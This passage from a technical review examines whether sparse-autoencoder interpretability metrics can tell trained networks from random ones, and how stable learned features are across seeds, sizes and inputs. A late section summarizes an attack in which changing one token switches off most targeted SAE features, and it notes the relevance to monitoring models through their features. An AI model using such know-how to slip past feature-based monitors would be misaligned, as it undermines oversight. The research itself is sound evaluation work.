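Even the random Othello model's score of 0.27 may mean very little, because a feature that is always active can score about as high. If an entry is true in a fraction p of positions, such a feature detects it with an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.26 when p is 0.15. An always-active feature would not raise the board reconstruction score, because it would fail the precision requirement.

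The random model does so much worse here because the test requires information that is not visible in any single token. Whether a knight is on f3 depends on all the moves so far, and only a network that has learned to track them will represent it in a simple way. Fuzzing, by contrast, gives high scores to any feature that is easy to describe, such as one that is active on the word *Stark*.

These results are strong evidence that SAEs can recover learned structure and that a suitable test can detect it. They do not show how much of a language model's dictionary consists of such structure. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures work only for these games and depend on which concepts they thought to include. Nobody has a comparable list of concepts for English text.

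### Similar scores do not mean similar features

The resemblance to the saliency test can mislead because the two tests compare different things. Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same image, so if the maps agreed, the explanation had not changed. Heap and colleagues trained a new SAE for each version of the model and compared average scores, without matching features between dictionaries. Two dictionaries could therefore score equally well without sharing any features.

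When dictionaries of trained and random models score alike, the problem is with the score, whereas a failed saliency test is evidence against the maps themselves. The trained model's dictionary may still be full of learned features, but a high average score cannot show that. A test closer to the saliency test would run both models on the same text and count how many of the trained model's features are active on the same tokens as some feature of the random model. The entropy results suggest that many features in later layers would have no such match.

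The published claim narrowed in the same direction. The January 2025 version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs offer "limited insights into the computational structure learned by the underlying model". The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, was retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It says explicitly that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that the problem lies in the average scores. Both versions include the entropy measurements, so the main change was in the conclusion, and the evidence supports the narrower claim.

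### The salmon in the scanner

Méloux and colleagues see results of this kind as one example of a wider problem. Their paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the type of photograph, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. The same mistake can mislead a researcher who tests thousands of dictionary features at once.

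The researchers' counterpart to the salmon is a BERT model with random weights. A linear classifier trained on its activations sorted film reviews better than chance. They also searched each layer's activations for directions that correlated with whether a review was positive, and several passed the usual 5 percent significance threshold. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they say these correlations would probably not survive that correction.

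They consider other cases harder. No correction removes the linear classifier's advantage over chance, because the activations do reflect the words in the reviews. Likewise, the "Stark" feature really is active on "Stark". A random transformer, unlike the salmon's brain, contains information about what it was shown, but that information isn't evidence that the network learned to compute anything.

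The remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with chance. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized copies, and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The trained network has to beat all 20 to get a p-value below 0.05, because a single copy that matches it raises p to 2/21, or about 0.10.

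Méloux and colleagues tried this on linear classifiers for three tasks:

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review (BERT) | All layers clearly better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of a named place (Pythia-160M) | Much better | Significantly better in the final layers |

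For the third task, they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest of each network. Even at the last layer of these random networks, the classifier explained about 38 percent of the variation in the places' coordinates. Much of the apparent "world map" was therefore already in the embeddings.

In the first row's experiment, beating chance, even by a wide margin, was not evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a test with only 20 copies can easily miss a moderate difference.

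Méloux and colleagues did not run the test on dictionaries, where it would take more compute because every randomized copy needs its own SAE. The result would also depend on the metric. Trained Pythia models might often fail to stand out from their randomized copies on average explanation scores, but the trained chess model almost certainly would stand out on board reconstruction.

### Why beating a random network is a low bar

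Méloux and colleagues, whose paper is also listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, call correcting such errors "a low bar". An explanation can do better than a random-network baseline and still be wrong. They recommend several baselines because each tests something different. For example, randomizing everything except the embeddings shows what was already in the embeddings, while comparison with a partly trained network shows what the rest of training added.

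Their deeper worry is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. They illustrate this with a tiny system that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that the output comes from A. When a researcher tests this by switching off everything else, the output still equals X. But the explanation that the output comes from B passes the same test. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are equally simple.

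A comparison with random networks would not help either, since both explanations would beat them. The researcher can instead set A to 0 and leave B alone. The output still equals X, which contradicts the claim that it comes from A alone. Setting B to 0 rules out the other explanation in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both units.

Dictionaries have a version of this problem. Méloux and colleagues group SAEs with the methods whose data allow many different solutions. One dictionary might have separate entries for stripes and grass, while another has a single entry for "zebra on grass". Both could reconstruct a trained network's activations well and score better than any dictionary from a random network, yet give different accounts of what the network represents.

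## Does a learned dictionary do better than a partly random one?

Heap and colleagues randomized the network and trained a complete SAE on it. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones. If an SAE with random directions scores as well as a fully trained one, a high score is not evidence that training found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew in advance.

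### Searching for 3,200 known features

The artificial data follow the superposition hypothesis exactly. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them at random strengths. In one version, all features were equally common. In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about 1 in 16 vectors and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000.

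They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct its input both from its whole dictionary and from the first part alone. Every SAE had 3,200 entries and about 20 active features per input, so its size and sparsity were correct. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary direction was above 0.8.

When features occurred at realistic frequencies, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all from among the most common features. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained 67 percent of the variance.

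In the abstract of the February version, Korznikov and colleagues gave a single figure, writing that SAEs recover "only 9% of true features" and so "fail at their core task". In the revised abstract, for the ICML 2026 conference, they attribute the low figures to three of four designs. This correction is important because TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed at a task that was possible. The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprisingly large, given that the two designs are nearly the same.

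A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for 0.35², or 12 percent, of the vector's squared length. If we keep adding directions to fit what is left over, 20 of them will account for most of the vector, even though they are unrelated to how it was made. An SAE's encoder is less thorough than this search, but its directions are trained rather than random.

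The 7 to 9 percent figure does not predict results for language models, because these artificial data have unusually many active features for their number of dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to the reading of any one feature. The same formula gives about 0.26 for the language model Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, if 160 features are active, but nobody knows the real number.

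### Features with parents and siblings

The features in this experiment also occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger artificial model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at a time, and some tend to occur together. Most features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Two siblings, such as "dog" and "bird", are never active together.

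Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of true features, because real dictionaries are probably also smaller than the number of features in the model. They matched each entry to the closest true feature and measured how well the entry's activity indicated that feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information that the SAEs missed.

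Reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well an SAE matched the true features. Matryoshka SAEs matched them best despite reconstructing badly. SAEs that use matching pursuit, which picks directions one at a time much as in the calculation above, had the best reconstruction but matched the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well, because they had learned to use accidental overlaps between directions.

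Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark too. The average cosine between a true feature and the closest dictionary direction was 0.64 for TopK with 20 active features and 0.83 with 100. The other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. Matryoshka came last, although it came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own comparison, which did not include TopK. The two studies used different training settings and measured matches differently. Because the ranking depends so much on these choices, it is a weak basis for choosing a design.

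A learned dictionary can contain useful information even when it is not accurate enough to use as it is. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a TopK SAE's directions as the starting point for a slower, more exact algorithm on a small artificial problem. Agreement with the true features rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within 5 rounds. When the algorithm started from random directions, agreement began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

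Data with known features can also be used to check the standard tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and added a perfect dictionary built from the true features. On a test called spurious correlation removal, which measures how well deleting a few features removes a bias from a classifier, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 SAEs. Sparse probing, another common test, mostly ranked the SAEs in line with how well they matched the true features. But in its easiest version, nearly all of them scored above 0.99, although their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

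All these results depend on assumptions about what real features are like. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a design that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations or their hierarchy, and that real networks may contain structure no one has thought to simulate.

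### Freezing half of the autoencoder

On a real network, nobody can count recovered features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. Each handicapped SAE trains on the same data as the full version, but one part of it starts random and stays random, or nearly so:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each feature.
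- In the *frozen encoder*, each feature responds to a random mix of the network's activations. Training can adjust only the threshold and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

Korznikov and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per dictionary, and repeated the comparison on a later layer and on Llama 3 8B. They compared the SAEs on four tests, including explained variance and an explanation score, for which a language model had to tell 50 passages that activate a feature from 50 that do not.

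Sparse probing tests whether single features correspond to known concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. For each concept, the researcher finds the feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a classifier on that feature alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5.

The fourth test, RAVEL, measures whether a researcher can use features to edit one fact without changing others. For example, the model initially gives France as the country Paris is in and French as the language spoken there. The researcher encodes the token "Paris" with the SAE and replaces some of the feature values, selected by a training procedure, with those for "Tokyo". The decoder turns the edited values back into an activation vector, and the model continues from there. If the edit succeeds, the model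 gives Japan as the country but still gives French as the language. The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and preserving the others.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features on layer 12 of Gemma.

| Version | Explained variance | Explanation score | Sparse probing | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
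| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | High | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract states that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all the tests. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing.

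The paper's significance tests each used three seeds. Across both SAE designs and all three layers, using the paper's preferred random starting values for each baseline, the trained SAE was significantly better than the fully frozen versions in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and editing. It was significantly better than the soft-frozen version in only 2 of 12. With so few seeds, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal.

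SAEs with fully frozen decoders reconstruct worse than trained ones. With JumpReLU, the frozen version explained 0.58 of the variance and the trained version explained 0.85. On probing, frozen versions sometimes do as well as trained ones. For example, both BatchTopK versions scored 0.70 with 225 active features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since a few of its tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

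### What a cosine of 0.8 leaves free

Most of the striking matches therefore come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the name suggests more randomness than it has. Call a feature's random starting direction r. A direction d of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. The squared lengths add up to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Training can choose u freely, so each direction can have a learned component of length 0.6.

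Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. A true feature is therefore almost perpendicular to r, so u can point almost exactly at it. The resulting dictionary direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with the true feature, about 30 times the typical value for two random directions.

Several features can also add up to a closer match to a learned direction than any one of them gives alone. Suppose four features have the same learned component u but different random starts, and are active together at equal strength. Their learned components add up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Their random components are nearly perpendicular, so their sum has a length of only about √4 × 0.8 = 1.6. The sum of the four features has a cosine of 0.83 with u, which would count as a recovered feature in the artificial experiment.

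Korznikov and colleagues instead conclude that an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder must be combining nearly fixed, random directions. They calculate that a given true feature has less than a 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This shows that no entry can point exactly at the true feature, but not that the entries contain little learned information.

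Their experiment with stricter limits helps settle the question. The table adds the length of the learned component that each limit allows. The last row is a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. It scores lower on reconstruction than the frozen decoder in the previous table, whose random directions imitate the spread of real activations.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Longest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
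|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing get only slightly worse as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. The larger change comes in the last step, where removing a learned component of at most 0.31 lowers explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43 and the editing score from 0.68 to 0.56. Small learned adjustments seem to account for much of the performance, so the soft-frozen decoder is better described as a partly trained SAE than as a random one.

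A partly random dictionary is still a useful baseline. Researchers name and steer with individual features, and a mostly random direction describes a concept poorly, even if it works well in combination with others. If such a dictionary can get a perfect score on a test, the test can't show that its individual directions are good descriptions of concepts. Ordinary SAEs may have a milder form of the same problem. In one training run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 percent of the training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to their random starting points.

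### Tests that never use the decoder

An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which may be enough to pass some tests. To check this, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published SAE for the same layer of Gemma, so that every feature kept its activations but had another feature's direction. A second control was a fully random SAE with the same number of active features.

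| Version | Sparse probing (five features) | Explanation score | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling has no effect on probing or explanation scores because neither test uses the decoder. When an SAE with a frozen decoder does well on these tests, it shows that an encoder can learn useful features without good decoder directions, not that training the whole SAE achieved nothing. The fully random SAE did worse on every test, but its probing score of 0.744 would seem good to anyone who assumed that a meaningless dictionary scores 0.5.

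The frozen encoder challenges these two tests more directly, since its features respond to random mixtures of activations. It does worse than the trained SAE on both tests, but some of its features have convincing labels. Korznikov and colleagues show examples such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", taken from the best-scoring features in a random sample of 200. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found something similar for random directions in BERT.

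Chanin estimates that, because of noise, two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.035 on one-feature probing before the difference is reliable. The gap in the abstract is only 0.03, so we can't tell from this test whether the trained SAE is slightly better or no better.

RAVEL does use the decoder, but it is informative only where edits work. An edit that changed nothing would preserve every other fact but fail to change the target, so its scores for the two would average about 0.5. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The baselines match the trained SAE there because hardly any edits succeed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same on the small model Pythia-160M, where scores were close to 0.49 whether the SAEs had trained on 5 million or 500 million tokens.

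That leaves layer 12 of Gemma, where the test can distinguish good edits from bad ones. The frozen decoder scored 0.55 there, only slightly better than making no edit, although it reached 0.62 at other sparsity levels. The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained SAE, and it reached 0.78 with 320 active features. The procedure learns which feature values to replace, so it can build a good edit from many features that mean little individually.

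### A criticism of the tests

Korznikov and colleagues have changed their paper's conclusion more than its data. In February, they concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", and a summary posted with the paper called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". In the latest version, they conclude that the standard metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they write that this is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence supports this narrower claim. Heap and colleagues also revised their claim to a narrower one that their evidence supports.

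Korznikov and colleagues found that handicapped TopK SAEs also score close to fully trained ones on Gemma, and inferred that TopK's success on artificial data is "an artifact of that simplified setup". This inference goes further than the evidence. If these metrics cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features, similar scores cannot show that TopK has failed to find them. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, which has a more realistic structure.

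Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, or crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds and report the gap on each metric separately. They also compared trained SAEs with random ones for CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, by looking at images from across each feature's activation range. They found clearer concepts in some trained features at two layers, but many features at the other two layers remained ambiguous.

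Some newer tests do separate trained directions from random ones. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained ordinary SAEs and SAEs with frozen decoders on two image networks. The frozen versions reconstructed worse, even with two to five times as many active features. Li then removed a feature, recorded how the network's output changed, and did the same with the feature's closest counterpart in another SAE. When both SAEs were ordinary ones, the second change closely reproduced the first for 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. When the counterpart came from a frozen decoder, this happened for none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting.

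The geometry of the directions makes a result of zero nearly certain. By Li's standard, two features can have nearly the same effect on the edited layer only if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.87, and a random direction almost never comes that close to a trained one. The soft-frozen decoder would probably fail too. If two such SAEs started from different random directions and learned the same component u for a feature, the cosine between their directions for that feature would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

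## Would another training run find the same features?

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) showed that saliency maps can change when a network's predictions do not. It compared two networks that always give the same output. The second network's images have a constant added to every pixel, which an offset in its first layer cancels. For example, a model with one input pixel x might output 2x + 1. At x = 0.5, the output is 2, and gradient times input gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. If we add 1 to the pixel and change the model to 2x − 1, the output is still 2, but gradient times input gives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The plain gradient is 2 in both cases. Integrated gradients stay the same only if the baseline shifts too.

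Two papers from 2019 changed the image instead. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered photographs imperceptibly so that the saliency map changed greatly but the predicted label stayed the same. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues made the map resemble a picture of their choice while barely changing the output. They traced this to curvature. Where a function bends sharply, a small step can change its slope a lot and its value very little. Both maps may then be correct gradients, so it is a mistake to treat either one as the only account of the prediction. Whether one result is the only account is also a question for dictionaries when the seed, size or input changes.

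### Two seeds, two lists

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so researchers have to match them before they can compare two dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different seeds. They matched the 32,768 features in one SAE one-to-one with those in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features met this standard. For a dictionary of 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

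Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These features had lower explanation scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87, although its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10. A researcher who trains one dictionary is therefore probably missing features that another seed would have found.

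In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent in at most 5 percent. The higher overlap may come from the different model, the smaller dictionary of 16,384 features or the looser matching standard, which ignored the encoder.

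Some studies report the average similarity between features instead of the share of features that match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs and argued that the field should make this consistency a priority. But the average would also be 0.80 if half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine similarity of 0.6, in which case only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

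### Chance, training time and random networks

An average similarity also needs a random baseline, because matching pairs each feature with the closest of thousands. The Pythia layer has 768 dimensions, and in a space that size a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with the closest of 32,768 others. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited computing power, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was within 1.5 percent of the value for random dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, uses the same kind of baseline.

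Short training explains part of the disagreement between runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2 percent after 5 million tokens to 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of features that almost never reappeared leveled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion tokens.

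Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the random network's features reappeared from one seed to the next, while a large share of the trained network's features did. Detection scores could still be high for the random network, much as Heap and colleagues had found. Reproducibility therefore passes a randomization test that explanation scores fail. A feature that keeps reappearing probably reflects something the network learned, though its label may still be wrong.

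### Features that split and merge

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the dictionary size by training eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2. To compare two sizes, they added a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the added feature duplicated it. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

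Other features in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions of features in the smaller ones, an effect called feature splitting. Some resembled several smaller-dictionary features at once, which suggests that features also merge. For example, if pictures show one of three shapes in one of three colors, a dictionary of six entries can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary of nine entries can have an entry for every combination, which makes it sparser because each picture needs only one active feature instead of two, but its entries are less basic.

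To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about 4 more general directions, chosen from a set of 2,304. The components of the Albert Einstein feature included ones for science, famous people, astronomy and Germany. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions. Related concepts may also have similar directions even if none of them is a compound, so this is better evidence of shared structure than of merging.

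### Why "animal" can fail on dogs

As with "zebra on grass", sparsity can favor an entry that merges two concepts even when the network represents them separately. Suppose a layer has one unit for "animal" and one for "dog". A cat gives the activations (1, 0) and a dog gives (1, 1), because every dog is an animal.

| Dictionary directions | Active on a cat | Active on a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Natural: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | animal at 1 | animal at 1, dog at 1 |
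| Merged: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | animal at 1 | dog at 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both pictures perfectly. For the dog, the natural dictionary uses two active features with a total activation of 2, while the merged one uses a single feature at 1.41. The merged dictionary is therefore sparser by both measures. Its encoder only has to keep "animal" off for dogs, which it can do by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

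The "animal" feature is then active on cats and horses but not on dogs. Its top-activating examples all fit the label, so they do not show that dogs are missing. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption and reproduced it with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

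Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In one for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words that start with S was inactive on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. Removing the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they took the "starts with S" component out of the direction and repeated the test, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore still represented the first letter of "short", even though the "starts with S" feature was inactive.

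Absorption gives one dictionary an advantage, but several dictionaries can also score equally well. A TopK SAE that allows two active features could represent the dog as 2 × (1, 0) + 1.41 × (−0.71, 0.71), which also equals (1, 1). The "dog" direction is different, although both features are active on exactly the same pictures as in the natural dictionary. Infinitely many other directions would work as well.

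An L1 penalty breaks this tie because it increases with the size of the activations. This may be one reason Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more reproducible than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but their L1 version explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent in some settings. Greater stability also wouldn't show which dictionary is right, because an L1 penalty favors the merged dictionary in the table too, so every run might absorb "animal" in the same way.

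### Features that survive in larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a network has one correct list of features. They assume that activations are sparse sums of feature directions, and prove that, under certain conditions, even a dictionary that is too small will recover the most common features rather than mixtures of them. A "zebra on grass" entry can represent a zebra on the savanna with one active feature instead of two, but a zebra in a stable then needs that entry plus another that subtracts the grass. Merging two concepts therefore helps only if they seldom occur apart.

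That proof does not cover the example in the table, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". A second theorem covers such hierarchies, but it requires the strengths of the general and specific features to vary separately. The merged entry reconstructed every dog only because "animal" and "dog" were always equally strong.

They tested the theory on two models that turn a text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a counterpart in each of the five larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. For principal component analysis, the overlap was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero. Some general features disappeared and came back as the dictionary grew. One for text beginning with "a" became less accurate, then improved again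 at the largest sizes. The dip vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest.

This last result may explain much of the apparent conflict with Leask and colleagues. Their dictionaries had about 35 to 44 active features at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active features from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. Training under a tight limit favors merged features. The two studies also used different kinds of models, and vectors that summarize whole texts may be easier to decompose than the activations inside GPT-2.

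### The features that matter most

Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely reappear usually matter little. They removed random groups of stable and unstable features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both reconstruction and next-token prediction far more. Labels mentioned fragments of words for 39 percent of unstable features and 11 percent of stable ones.

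However, the unstable directions together occupied a lower-dimensional part of the activation space, and this part was much the same in every run. Two runs can find the same plane but different directions within it. In an artificial test with 100 features, the 20 confined to one plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. The test shows that features can become unstable in this way, but not that this explains every unstable feature in a language model.

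*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* seems to report the opposite. It ranks features by how much worse the model predicts text when each one is removed. In five models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, on average. Among 50 features chosen at random, only 19 to 27 lacked one.

The cause is a single direction that carries up to 99.9 percent of the variation in activations, because a few tokens have enormous values. A TopK SAE can rebuild this direction from one feature or from several that partly cancel. For example, (1, 1) + (1, −1) and (1, 2) + (1, −2) both equal (2, 0). Each run finds a different combination. Removing one feature from a combination destroys the cancellation, which makes that feature look very important. The same direction also inflates explained variance. One set of SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance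 but left a third of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Adding a small L1 penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of reproducible features in the top 50 from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterward also worked, giving shares of 73 to 99.5 percent in the affected models. Neither result contradicts Gerasimov and colleagues, because these features make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary and their random groups would have contained few of them. Separating out the dominant direction corrects the ranking, but dictionaries from different runs still overlapped by only 44 to 68 percent overall.

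Even features with similar directions may have different effects. In Li's experiment, removing a feature's counterpart from another run often failed to reproduce the original effect. Li calculates a pair's error at the edited layer as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how similarly the features are active across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c is 0.7, the error is at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, even when the features are active in perfect proportion. That is twice the 0.25 that Li allows, so the usual threshold for a shared feature is lenient. Directions alone can also mislead completely. When Li kept an SAE's directions but swapped the encoder parts among its features, every pair had a cosine of 1 and none reproduced the effect.

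The choice of seed can therefore decide the outcome of an experiment. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested the causal effect of directions from 15 dictionaries. All of them beat a random direction, but changing the seed alone moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points. This was larger than the effect being tested, so a single seed would have provided only weak evidence.

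### One changed word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) also tested dictionaries in a similar way to how Ghorbani and colleagues tested saliency maps. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, they searched for a single token that would change a prompt's active features as much as possible. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, replacing or adding one token left only 20 to 30 percent of the most active features in place. The attack could also switch off about 90 percent of the individual features it targeted.

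The researchers then checked whether the network's representation had changed as much. They had trained linear classifiers on the activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the attack, the classifiers' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The dictionary therefore changed far more than the network's representation of these properties, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor a model through its features.

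This evidence is weaker than the evidence against saliency maps. The prompts had only 5 to 30 tokens, so changing one token could change the meaning, and some features should respond to that. Such a change would not affect a classifier for a broad property. The synonym test is fairer because the meaning stays roughly the same. Replacing one word with a synonym still changed about 30 percent of the most active features, but it did not switch any of the individually selected features on or off. Li and colleagues write that their results are not a verdict against SAEs and suggest filtering out the unreliable activations.

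### Stability from a shared starting point

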